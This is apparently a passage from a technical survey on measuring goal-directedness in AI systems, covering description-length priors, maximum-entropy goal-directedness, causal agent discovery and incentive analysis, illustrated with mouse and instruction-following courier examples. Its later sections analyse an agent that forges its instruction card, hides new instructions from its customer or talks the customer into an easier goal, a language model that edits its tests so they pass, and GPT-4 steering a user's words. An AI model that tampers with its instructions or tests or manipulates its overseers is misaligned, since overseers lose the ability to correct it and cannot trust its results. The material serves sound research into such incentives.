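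The comparison is also limited in the other direction, because devices can be redescribed as agents. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a reward function that gives 1 whenever the system does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. A planner that takes the best immediate reward then reproduces the policy. They argue that any reasonable programming language can express this construction in a few extra bits, so a preference for short programs does not rule it out. The construction is the goal attributed to the lectern, written as a program. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description length. This is the same ambiguity that gives the follower and the contrarian equal scores.

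These limits depend on the programming language. Grünwald explains that program lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, which stops mattering once there is enough data. For a small sample, the choice of language can decide the result. The whole record of the follower's ten trips takes about five bits, and details of syntax could easily take more bits than that.

A possible remedy is to penalize computing time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a prior in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. Running for a million steps lowers a program's weight as much as adding about 20 bits to its length. This penalizes a device with a slow planner hidden inside it, so agents regain some of their advantage. The penalty makes no difference to the corridor, where copying a word takes almost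 no time.

Orseau and colleagues point out that this remedy may make everything look like an agent, because it penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning. They suggest compensating by doubling the exponent in the goal's penalty, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This adds a second bias to offset the first, and they give no argument that the two cancel out.

### Comparing random rewards

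*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) replaces the lists of devices and goals with random sampling. It describes three ways to generate a policy: choose one uniformly at random, assign random rewards to every transition (dense rewards) and take a near-optimal policy for them, or do the same with rewards on only a few transitions (sparse rewards). Sparse rewards stand in for simple goals. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example its probability under sparse rewards divided by its probability under dense rewards.

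The ratio can be estimated by training a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives probability p to the more goal-directed method, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). In small random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier could tell policies optimised for some reward from random ones, mainly by how often they stayed in the same state. It could not reliably tell policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense ones there.

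They had more success with language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, computing the training loss either on one random token per sequence or on all of them. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds of model apart, including when they were fine-tuned on a different dataset. This is evidence that the training method leaves a detectable trace, but the link between a sparse loss and having a goal is only an analogy. Rajcic and Søgaard add that neither probes of this kind nor behavioural measures can easily distinguish a goal, such as winning a match, from a more specific version of it, such as winning within a time limit.

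The courier's ratio again depends on where the instruction goes. If the random rewards may differ for each pair of word and side, each of the four deterministic couriers has a 1/4 probability of being optimal, the same as under random choice, so every ratio is 1. If the reward depends only on the side reached, the fixed mover is optimal half the time and has a ratio of 2, while the follower is never the unique best policy and has a ratio of 0.

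## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness with an instruction among the inputs

Measures based on description lengths and random rewards compare goal-driven behaviour with behaviour from some other source. MacDermott and colleagues use a simpler comparison, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing uniformly. For a system that takes instructions, the score depends heavily on whether the utility function may refer to the instruction.

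### From a utility function to a prediction

The analyst first draws a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows stand for direct causal effects. Each variable is a decision, a utility or a chance event. The arrows into a decision come from the variables the system can observe when it decides. In the mouse example, the position of the cheese (S) has an arrow to the mouse's move (D), and both have arrows to whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). The analyst then adds a hypothesised utility that depends on T, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

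Even if the mouse wants cheese, an observer does not yet know how good the mouse is at getting it. MEG therefore covers every level of competence. A number u is an attainable expected utility if some policy achieves u on average. The mouse can attain every number from −1, if it always runs away from the cheese, to +1, if it always gets the cheese.

Many policies can achieve the same u. The mouse averages 0.6 if it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time on either side. It also averages 0.6 if it never misses cheese on the left and finds cheese on the right 60 percent of the time. MEG uses the most random policy for each u, the one with the highest entropy:

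H(π) = −Σ_D E_π[log π(D | Pa_D)]

Pa_D is what the system observes before decision D. Of the two mouse policies, MEG uses the first because it has the higher entropy (0.50 versus 0.34). The second also assumes that the mouse does better on the left, and the mouse's average performance gives no reason to assume that.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to choose the highest-entropy distribution, which is that it gives the smallest expected prediction loss if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts. They also explain that the formula counts only the randomness of the decisions because counting the randomness of the whole course of events would bias the predicted policy towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

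Finding the most random policy for a given u means maximising entropy plus β times expected utility. The number β is called the rationality parameter. For a single decision, the solution is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

When β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy takes the best action more reliably, and when β is negative, the worst action is the most likely. When β is positive, the policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility less often than mistakes that lose little, whereas the planner that Orseau and colleagues assume makes mistakes at the same rate however much utility they lose.

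When there are several decisions in a row, the expected utility in this formula has to include what happens later. An algorithm called soft value iteration computes it backwards from the last step:

Q_t(d, s) = E[U_t + V_(t+1)(s′) | d, s]

V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ_d exp(β Q_t(d, s))

The score is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ_D (log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))]

where |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. The first logarithm measures how probable the hypothesis made the action that the system took, and the second measures how probable a uniform guess made it. Both are natural logarithms, so the score is in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

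MacDermott and colleagues calculate this score for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Under the predicted policy, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of its actions under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

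The best β is always the one at which the predicted policy has the same expected utility as the system, because the slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β is E_π[U] − E_π_β[U], which is zero at that point. The accuracy is a concave function of β, so gradient ascent can find its maximum.

A mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time may be doing its best with a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that measures like MEG do not separate goal-directedness from capability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so a weak system can score high.

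An analyst can answer part of this objection by drawing the diagram differently. Suppose the mouse perceives only a smell that points to the correct side 80 percent of the time, and always follows it. If the arrow into the mouse's decision comes from the smell instead of the cheese's position, following the smell is the only optimal policy, and the mouse scores 0.69 instead of 0.19. This doesn't help when the mouse is bad at planning, because the analyst has no observation to replace with a poorer one.

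### Scale, bounds and sign

Utility functions have no natural unit, so doubling every utility shouldn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is the same for U and aU + b, for any nonzero a. The two functions have the same set of maximum-entropy policies, and MEG depends only on that set.

The result would fail if β were always 1. A mouse that always gets the cheese would then have an average log probability of −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, so changing the units would make it appear more goal-directed. The 80 percent mouse's average would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the utilities double.

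The score lies between 0 and Σ_D log|dom(D)|. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. But some deterministic policies also score 0, and the follower can be one of them.

A system also scores 0 for any utility that its decisions can't affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random one is the uniform policy. Rajcic and Søgaard test this property with examples about mice. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, and they point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. This is true but seems harmless, because nothing the mouse could do would be evidence for or against its wanting cheese. In another, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and they argue that the score depends on what it means to affect a utility. It doesn't, because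 both moves lead to the same utility, which makes MEG 0 even if the diagram has an arrow from the move to the outcome.

Since a may be negative, U and −U give the same score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as reasonable, because they want to measure how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. For readers who disagree, they suggest multiplying the score by the sign of E_π[U] − E_unif[U], where the second term is the expected utility of acting at random. Policies that do worse than random then score below zero. The choice matters a great deal to someone giving instructions, because the unsigned score does not distinguish obedience from defiance.

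### The instruction as a target variable

An analyst may know which variables a system's goal involves without knowing the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define MEG for a set of target variables, as the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves three utility functions to try: one is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one is higher when it doesn't, and one is the same either way.

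In the courier's diagram, the word G has an arrow to the move D, which has an arrow to the final location L. Suppose that both words are equally likely and that location is the only target variable. A utility function over location can't refer to the word, so the policy it predicts goes left with the same probability q after either word. The follower goes left after one word and right after the other, which gives the prediction an average log probability of ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = ½, where the prediction is a coin toss, so the follower scores 0. (If one word were more common than the other, the follower would score above 0.)

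Target variables must include something the decision affects, but they may also include variables that come before it, so MacDermott and colleagues can recommend adding the instruction. Adding it makes the instruction-match utility available, which predicts the follower's behavior perfectly and raises its score from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.693.

An analyst who has a record of trips but not the policy can estimate this score by averaging over the trips, if the record includes the words of the instruction.

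But once the instruction is a target, the analyst can choose from many more utility functions. The table below gives each courier's score in nats when both words are equally likely.

| Courier | Any utility over location | Instruction-match utility, unsigned | Instruction-match utility, signed | Any utility over instruction and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
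| Fixed mover | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Contrarian | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the follower, the fixed mover and the contrarian all have the maximum score, because an analyst can fit a utility function over word and location to each of them. The score in that column is always ln 2 − H(D | G), where H(D | G) is the randomness that remains in the move once the word is known. It measures how predictable the courier's move is given the word, regardless of whether the courier does as it is told.

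The problem gets worse with more places. With ten instructions and ten places, there are 10¹⁰ possible couriers that never act at random, and each gets the maximum score of ln 10, or 2.30. Specifying one of them takes about 33 bits. A description-length measure would subtract those bits from the evidence, but MEG subtracts nothing for the choice of goal.

MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as one possible safeguard. Their own safeguard is to leave the system's actions out of the target variables, so a utility function has to predict the actions through their effects. This fails in the corridor because each location corresponds to exactly one action. It would work better in a maze, where no utility function over rooms would predict a courier that wanders. But a contrarian that walks efficiently to the wrong room would still score as well as the follower,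 because the utility function can pair each word with the wrong room.

To tell these couriers apart, the analyst has to restrict the set of utility functions. If the instruction-match utility is the only candidate, the fixed mover scores 0, because it carries out the instruction half the time, no better than chance. The contrarian still scores 0.693 on the unsigned measure and −0.693 on the signed one.

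Choosing a different target variable has the same effect. Suppose a customer gave the instruction and is satisfied if and only if the courier carries it out. If satisfaction is the only target, there are again only three utility functions to try, and the scores are the same as for the instruction-match utility. Whether the mouse gets the cheese is the same kind of target.

One of the paper's theorems helps explain why location can't replace satisfaction as the target. If a set of variables blocks every path in the diagram between the decisions and a later variable, the system's MEG for that set is at least as high as its MEG for the later variable. Location alone does not meet this condition, because the word influences both the courier's move and the customer's satisfaction. The word and the location together do meet it, and the follower's score for the pair is 0.693, no lower than its score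 for satisfaction.

### An average over prompts

When the inputs include the instruction, the score is an average of separate scores, one for each prompt. MacDermott and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their definitions.

Suppose that instruction g arrives at the start with probability P(g), that the system can see it throughout, and that it does not alter the environment's dynamics. Suppose also that the environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Let T be the target variables that describe the outcome, such as the side the courier reaches. Then

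MEG_(G,T)(π) = Σ_g P(g) MEG_T(π_g)

where both sides are suprema, meaning values that the scores can approach as closely as we like but may not reach. The proof has four steps.

1. A utility function over instructions and outcomes is a collection of utility functions over outcomes, one for each instruction. Call them U_g.
2. Soft value iteration works backwards through pairs of state and instruction, and the instruction never changes. The values for instruction g therefore depend only on U_g. Under that instruction, the predicted policy is the one that U_g alone would predict with the same β.
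3. The overall predictive accuracy is therefore the average of the separate accuracies, weighted by P(g). None of these can be higher than MEG_T(π_g), so the left side can't exceed the right.
4. Now choose the best utility function and the best β_g for each instruction. Multiplying a utility function by a constant changes the predicted policy in the same way as multiplying β by it. If we multiply each chosen utility function by its own β_g and set the overall β to 1, every separate prediction is as good as it can be, so the left side can't be lower than the right.

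If one of the best β_g is infinite, the last step can only be carried out approximately, so the result is stated in terms of suprema. For example, a courier might always obey "left" but obey "right" only 80 percent of the time. Then π_left scores 0.693 and π_right scores 0.193, for an average of 0.443. To predict both policies perfectly, a utility function would have to make the correct side infinitely more important after "left" than after "right". Finite utility functions can get arbitrarily close to 0.443 but can't reach it.

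The lopsided courier scores only 0.368 under the instruction-match utility. This utility weights both instructions equally, so the prediction based on it has the same error rate after each word. That rate is 10 percent, because the courier succeeds 90 percent of the time across both words. The gap between 0.368 and 0.443 comes entirely from the courier's uneven obedience.

If the prompt did alter the dynamics, for example because the word "left" locked the door on the right, the average would still hold. But each π_g's score would then come from a different environment, so π_left and π_right could score differently because their tasks were different.

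A fixed-goal score also can't exceed the score with the instruction included, because a fixed goal is the special case in which all the U_g are the same function, and letting them differ can't lower the maximum. For the lopsided courier, the best fixed goal is being on the left. It scores just 0.020 because the courier goes left on only 60 percent of its trips.

In the corridor, the best fixed-goal score is ln 2 − H(D), and the score with the instruction included is ln 2 − H(D | G). The difference, H(D) − H(D | G), is the mutual information between word and move, or how much knowing the word reduces an observer's uncertainty about the move. It is 0.693 for the follower and the contrarian, 0.423 for the lopsided courier, and 0 for the fixed mover and the coin-tosser.

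An analyst who calculates both scores can therefore tell the follower from the fixed mover and the coin-tosser without knowing what the words mean. But the scores don't distinguish the follower from the contrarian, because their moves depend on the word to the same degree. To tell which of them is obeying, the analyst has to know what "left" means.

### Broad instructions and narrow goals

The paper's experiments show what happens when a system's behaviour fits a narrower goal than the one an analyst has in mind, though they do not involve instructions. The environment is CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row in between. At each step, wind has a 30 percent chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent receives +10 in a goal square, −10 on the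 cliff and −1 anywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to as many as four and calculated an optimal policy for each size. They scored each policy with known-utility MEG, using the actual reward function, and with unknown-utility MEG, training a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicts the policy. The scores are much higher than the mouse's because they add up over many decisions.

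| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Every policy in the table is optimal for its reward function, yet the known-utility score falls by about half as the goal region grows, despite rising a little between three squares and four. A larger region is easier to reach, so more policies do well, and doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The unknown-utility score hardly changes because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well.

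The unknown-utility figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best utility function. Training did not find it in the first row. The actual reward is itself a function of the agent's square, so a perfect search would have scored at least 37.8.

An instruction can also be broad. Suppose a courier with ten places to choose from is told to go to any of the first five, and always goes to the third. The instruction-match utility predicts each of the five with equal probability, so the courier scores ln(1/5) − ln(1/10), or 0.693. It scores ln 10, or 2.30, for the goal of being at the third place. The courier always follows its instruction, but it scores higher for the narrower goal because that goal predicts its choice exactly.

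A low instruction-match score can therefore mean that the instruction was easy to satisfy. An obedient courier scores 2.30 for "go to the third place", 0.693 for "go to any of the first five" and 0 for "go anywhere you like". The average score over a mixture of prompts therefore depends on both how obedient the system is and how demanding its users are. It would be fairer to compare each score with the highest possible score for the same instruction.

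The remaining 1.61 nats in the courier's case come from a preference that the instruction did not mention. It could be a harmless habit, such as going to the nearest suitable place, or the courier could want to reach the third place for reasons of its own. Language models have preferences like this too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gave a model a grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

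This is a numerical example of the difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard raise about more specific versions of a goal. When behaviour fits both a general goal and a more specific version of it, MEG scores the specific version higher. Locking the third place and seeing whether the courier goes to another of the five could help decide between them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of this kind might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

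In another experiment, they took an optimal policy and replaced some of its actions with random ones.

| Share of random actions | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But the known-utility score is already very low when only 10 percent of the actions are random, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with a single goal square. The paper does not explain this drop, but the cliff is probably responsible. A policy with a high β almost never steps off the cliff, so it fits the data badly if there are even a few random steps over the edge, while a policy with a β low enough to allow for those steps predicts the other actions poorly. If so, a few serious mistakes could also sharply lower the instruction-match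 score of a system that usually follows its instructions.

### A language model's own text

MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it writes. A language model's actions are the tokens (words and pieces of words) it writes, so a utility function over its text is a utility function over its actions. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the analyst can choose from enough utility functions.

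Gleave and Toyer show that in a deterministic environment, such as one where each action adds a token to the text so far, soft value iteration gives each sequence of actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the utility of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it, the predicted policy with β = 1 is the model itself, so no prediction could be better. For replies of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is n ln V minus the entropy of the model's replies.

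With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, the maximum score is about 1,082 nats. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt reaches it, even if the answer is nonsense. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, can also raise its score. Including the prompt among the target variables does not prevent this, because the score is then an average over prompts and each π_g already has the maximum.

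The target variables should be things that the model's output brings about. For a model fixing a bug, the target can be whether the program passes its tests. If the user wants the text itself, the target can be a property of that text, such as whether a poem has fourteen lines. Random tokens would almost never produce working code or a fourteen-line poem, so success at either is strong evidence of goal-directedness.

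Choosing the targets still requires judgment. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a model's score will be misleadingly low if the model is pursuing something the analyst did not think to measure, as may happen when the instruction is left out of the follower's targets. The score also depends on how finely the targets divide up the outcomes, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating it as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

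The score is harder to calculate for these targets than for text. MEG compares the model with policies that do equally well but are as random as possible, so the analyst has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. A laptop was enough for CliffWorld, which has forty squares. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be intractable in some larger environments, and they did not try it on a language model.

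## Causal tests of agency and of incentives over the instruction

MEG scores a policy only on the situations it meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores, for example if different first actions take them to different parts of the environment. Causal tests change a system's circumstances and check whether its behaviour changes too.

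### Acting for a reason

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

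They use the rock to criticise the description-length measure of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system does and so might count the rock as an agent. They also object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress. This objection applies to a single trip by the courier.

To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable in a causal diagram with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule.

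In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. The mechanism of the mouse's position is p, and the mechanism of whether it gets the cheese is q.

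An experimenter can discover that the mouse is an agent in three steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, keep the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's decision rule changes. If p falls to 0.25, choosing left becomes the better option and the mouse switches. It also switches if q falls to 0.1. The experimenter draws an arrow from each of these mechanisms to the decision rule.
2. Find out which variables matter to the mouse for their own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in p, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the diagram, so the response to q can't be explained in this way.
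3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to q as well.

The experimenter then labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility. The mouse must be able to learn of each change, perhaps by repeating the task many times under the new conditions. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents always act optimally and never switch between equally good rules.

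### A courier with frozen parameters

A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent together. Similarly, they treat the training process in reinforcement learning as part of an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't an agent on its own.

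The follower has frozen parameters too. Suppose someone reverses its controls, so that a step to the left takes it to the right-hand side. When told "left", it still steps left and ends up on the wrong side. We could call the follower and its training process together an agent, but we could say the same of a fixed mover whose trainers had rewarded it for reaching the left. Including the training process therefore doesn't help to distinguish a system that takes instructions from one that doesn't.

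A language model's parameters are usually frozen during use, but unlike the thermostat, the model can be told of a change through its prompt. To represent this, suppose the courier's card also has a note under the word that describes the controls as normal or reversed, and the courier has learned to use both the word and the note. The table shows what the courier does when the word is "left".

| Actual controls | Note on the card | Step | Where it ends up |
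|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | "Normal" | Left | Left |
| Reversed | "Normal" | Left | Right |
| Reversed | "Reversed" | Right | Left |
| Normal | "Reversed" | Right | Right |

In the second row, the effects of the courier's steps have changed, but the card doesn't show this, and the courier behaves as before. In the third row, the card describes the change and the courier adapts. In the last row, the courier adapts to a change that hasn't happened. It follows the same rule in all four rows. It steps towards the named side if the note reads "normal" and away from it if the note reads "reversed".

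In the third row, the courier could have changed its policy or applied the same policy to a new input. Kenton and colleagues regard humans as clear examples of agents, and mention that it is easy to tell a person in ordinary language that their actions will have new consequences. We can tell this courier in much the same way. If the note is just a new input to the same policy, then someone could say the same about the news a person hears, and people would fail the test too.

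### One courier, two diagrams

The same question arises for the plain follower, whose card contains only the word. Suppose the customer is satisfied if the courier does what the card says.

An analyst can draw the card as an ordinary variable with an arrow to the courier's move. The decision rule is then the whole table that maps words to moves. This table never changes because the follower's parameters are frozen, so the procedure finds no agent.

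The analyst could instead label the card as a mechanism, since it determines how the customer's satisfaction depends on the courier's move. The decision rule is now "step left" or "step right", and it changes whenever the card does. If the card is blank whenever the move makes no difference to the customer, the follower also passes the third step. The procedure then labels the follower's move a decision and the customer's satisfaction its utility.

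| Courier | Card as an ordinary variable | Card as a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | No agent | Agent |
| Fixed mover | No agent | No agent |
| Contrarian | No agent | Agent |
| Coin-tosser | No agent | No agent |

The contrarian gets the same result as the follower because the procedure checks only whether the decision rule changes. It identifies the variable that the courier's utility depends on, but not which values of that variable are better.

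MacDermott and colleagues criticise the procedure for this reason. Their mouse example has the same causal structure as the one on the ice, but they draw the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable. The procedure finds an agent in the version with mechanism variables and none in the version without them, although the two are essentially the same causal model. They object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. They define MEG for ordinary causal models, which don't need such labels, but an analyst still has to decide whether the instruction is a target variable.

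Kenton and colleagues suggest making the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables more concrete by supposing that the mouse repeats its task many times. A change in a mechanism lasts for every round, so the mouse can learn from earlier rounds, while a change in an ordinary variable affects only one round. A new word for each trip would then be an ordinary variable, and a standing instruction that a company sets for a year would be a mechanism. This works well for a mouse that has to learn by experience, but less well for the follower, which obeys both kinds of instruction on the first trip.

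They also accept that the labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the analyst leaves out the readings instead. This seems reasonable, because each diagram is used to answer a different question about the same events. MacDermott and colleagues' objection is harder to answer, since relabelling one variable changes the result even when the causal facts stay the same.

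Including the customer in the diagram creates another difficulty. The customer chooses a word in order to be satisfied, and the courier's move serves the same goal. Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure can't separate agents that share a utility. When they apply it to a human and a robot that is trying to help, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would also treat a customer and a fully obedient courier as one agent.

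### Incentives to read the card and to change it

After choosing a diagram with a decision and a utility, an analyst can ask what an optimal agent would respond to and what it would try to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines both kinds of incentive for an agent with a single decision.

An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the agent's decision. Everitt and colleagues note that we may want an AI system to have such an incentive on its shutdown button. The courier has a response incentive on the word if its utility depends on whether the instruction is carried out, but not if its utility depends only on where it ends up, because the word then provides no useful information.

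An instrumental control incentive exists on a variable X if the agent's utility depends on how its decision affects X. To test for one, start with an optimal policy. Then give X the value that it would have had under some other decision d, while the actual decision continues to affect everything else in the usual way. There is a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, this changes expected utility:

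E[U_(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here pa is what the agent observes before it decides, and U_(X_d) is its utility when X takes the value it would have had under d. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that, roughly, the agent can gain by controlling X or would lose utility if it couldn't.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. For example, a system that recommends posts to get clicks can influence its users' opinions, and those opinions affect what they click on. The system may therefore have an incentive to change their opinions.

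The courier could have a similar incentive if it could swap its card for another one. Suppose one side of the corridor is now much further away, and going there subtracts 0.4 from the courier's utility. Satisfying the card adds 1, and the card says "far". The courier's goal could be to satisfy either the original card or whichever card it is holding at the end.

| What the courier does | Value if the original card counts | Value if the final card counts |
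|---|---|---|
| Keeps the card and goes to the far side | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keeps the card and goes to the near side | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the card for "near" and goes to the near side | 0 | 1 |
| Swaps the card for "near" and goes to the far side | 0.6 | −0.4 |

If the courier can't swap the card, only the first two rows are available, and the two goals give the same value to every action, so we couldn't distinguish them from any record of its trips. If it can swap the card, a courier that cares about the original card still gets at most 0.6, by going to the far side, while one that cares about the final card gets 1 by swapping and staying near.

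The path criterion distinguishes the two cases. The courier's decision affects the final card in both, but the final card affects the courier's utility only in the second. A language model told to make a program pass its tests is in a position similar to the second case if it can edit the tests.

The criterion doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The courier gains 0.4 by swapping, so a penalty of more than 0.4 for touching the card would stop it from swapping. The diagram has the same arrows whether the gain is 0.4 or 0.004.

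A courier that cares about the original card also has a drawback, because it will ignore any new card that the customer writes during the trip. Suppose the card says "near" and the customer wants to replace it with "far". A courier that cares about the final card will obey the new one if it has to, but the change lowers its value from 1 to 0.6, so it has a reason to keep the card out of the customer's reach. A third possible goal is to satisfy the last card that the customer wrote. This removes the reason to forge a card, but the courier would still do better if the customer wrote "near", so it has a reason to talk the customer into that. Everitt and colleagues use control incentives of this kind to describe the worry that an advanced AI system would manipulate its objective or its human overseer.

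The path criterion is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. To protect users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separate model of each user's original preferences. This removes the path through users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that people usually build such models from past clicks, so the predictions depend on how users react to recommended posts. The system may then still adapt to those reactions, although the original diagram shows no path. They conclude that we can trust the criterion only if no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to another mechanism. The courier's trainers could make a similar mistake if they drew the reward as depending on the original card when the program that calculates it reads whichever card the courier hands in.

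### Testing a language model for intention

A control incentive concerns what an optimal agent would have reason to influence. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask what a particular agent was trying to bring about when it acted. On their basic definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, he intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

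In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intended an outcome if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcome fixed as π would have made it]

The full definition covers outcomes that matter only in combination and outcomes that the agent intends only in some situations. It also rules out fixing anything unnecessarily, so side effects like Alice's car don't count as intended.

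For the courier that cares about the final card, π is to swap the card and go to the near side, which gives a utility of 1. If the card were going to say "near" anyway, going to the near side without swapping would also give 1. The courier therefore intended the card to say "near". A courier that cares about the original card might also swap it, since swapping doesn't reduce its utility, and then go to the far side as instructed. But it didn't intend the card to change, because the final card doesn't affect its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an outcome can be intended only if it lies on a path from the decision to a utility, which is also the criterion for a control incentive.

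This definition requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and utility, so the paper also gives a behavioural version that doesn't. An experimenter guarantees the outcome, and if the agent then changes its policy, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. The two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent carried on to the end as before, so it had not been aiming for the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in various places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. As with the two goals for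 the card, the difference became visible only when someone changed the situation.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4 by editing its prompt. They told it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed it was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting at bananas. By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say "banana" and didn't intend the user to say "apple".

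In another version, the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". It treated "monkey" as a means to "banana", just as the mouse on the ice treats its position as a means.

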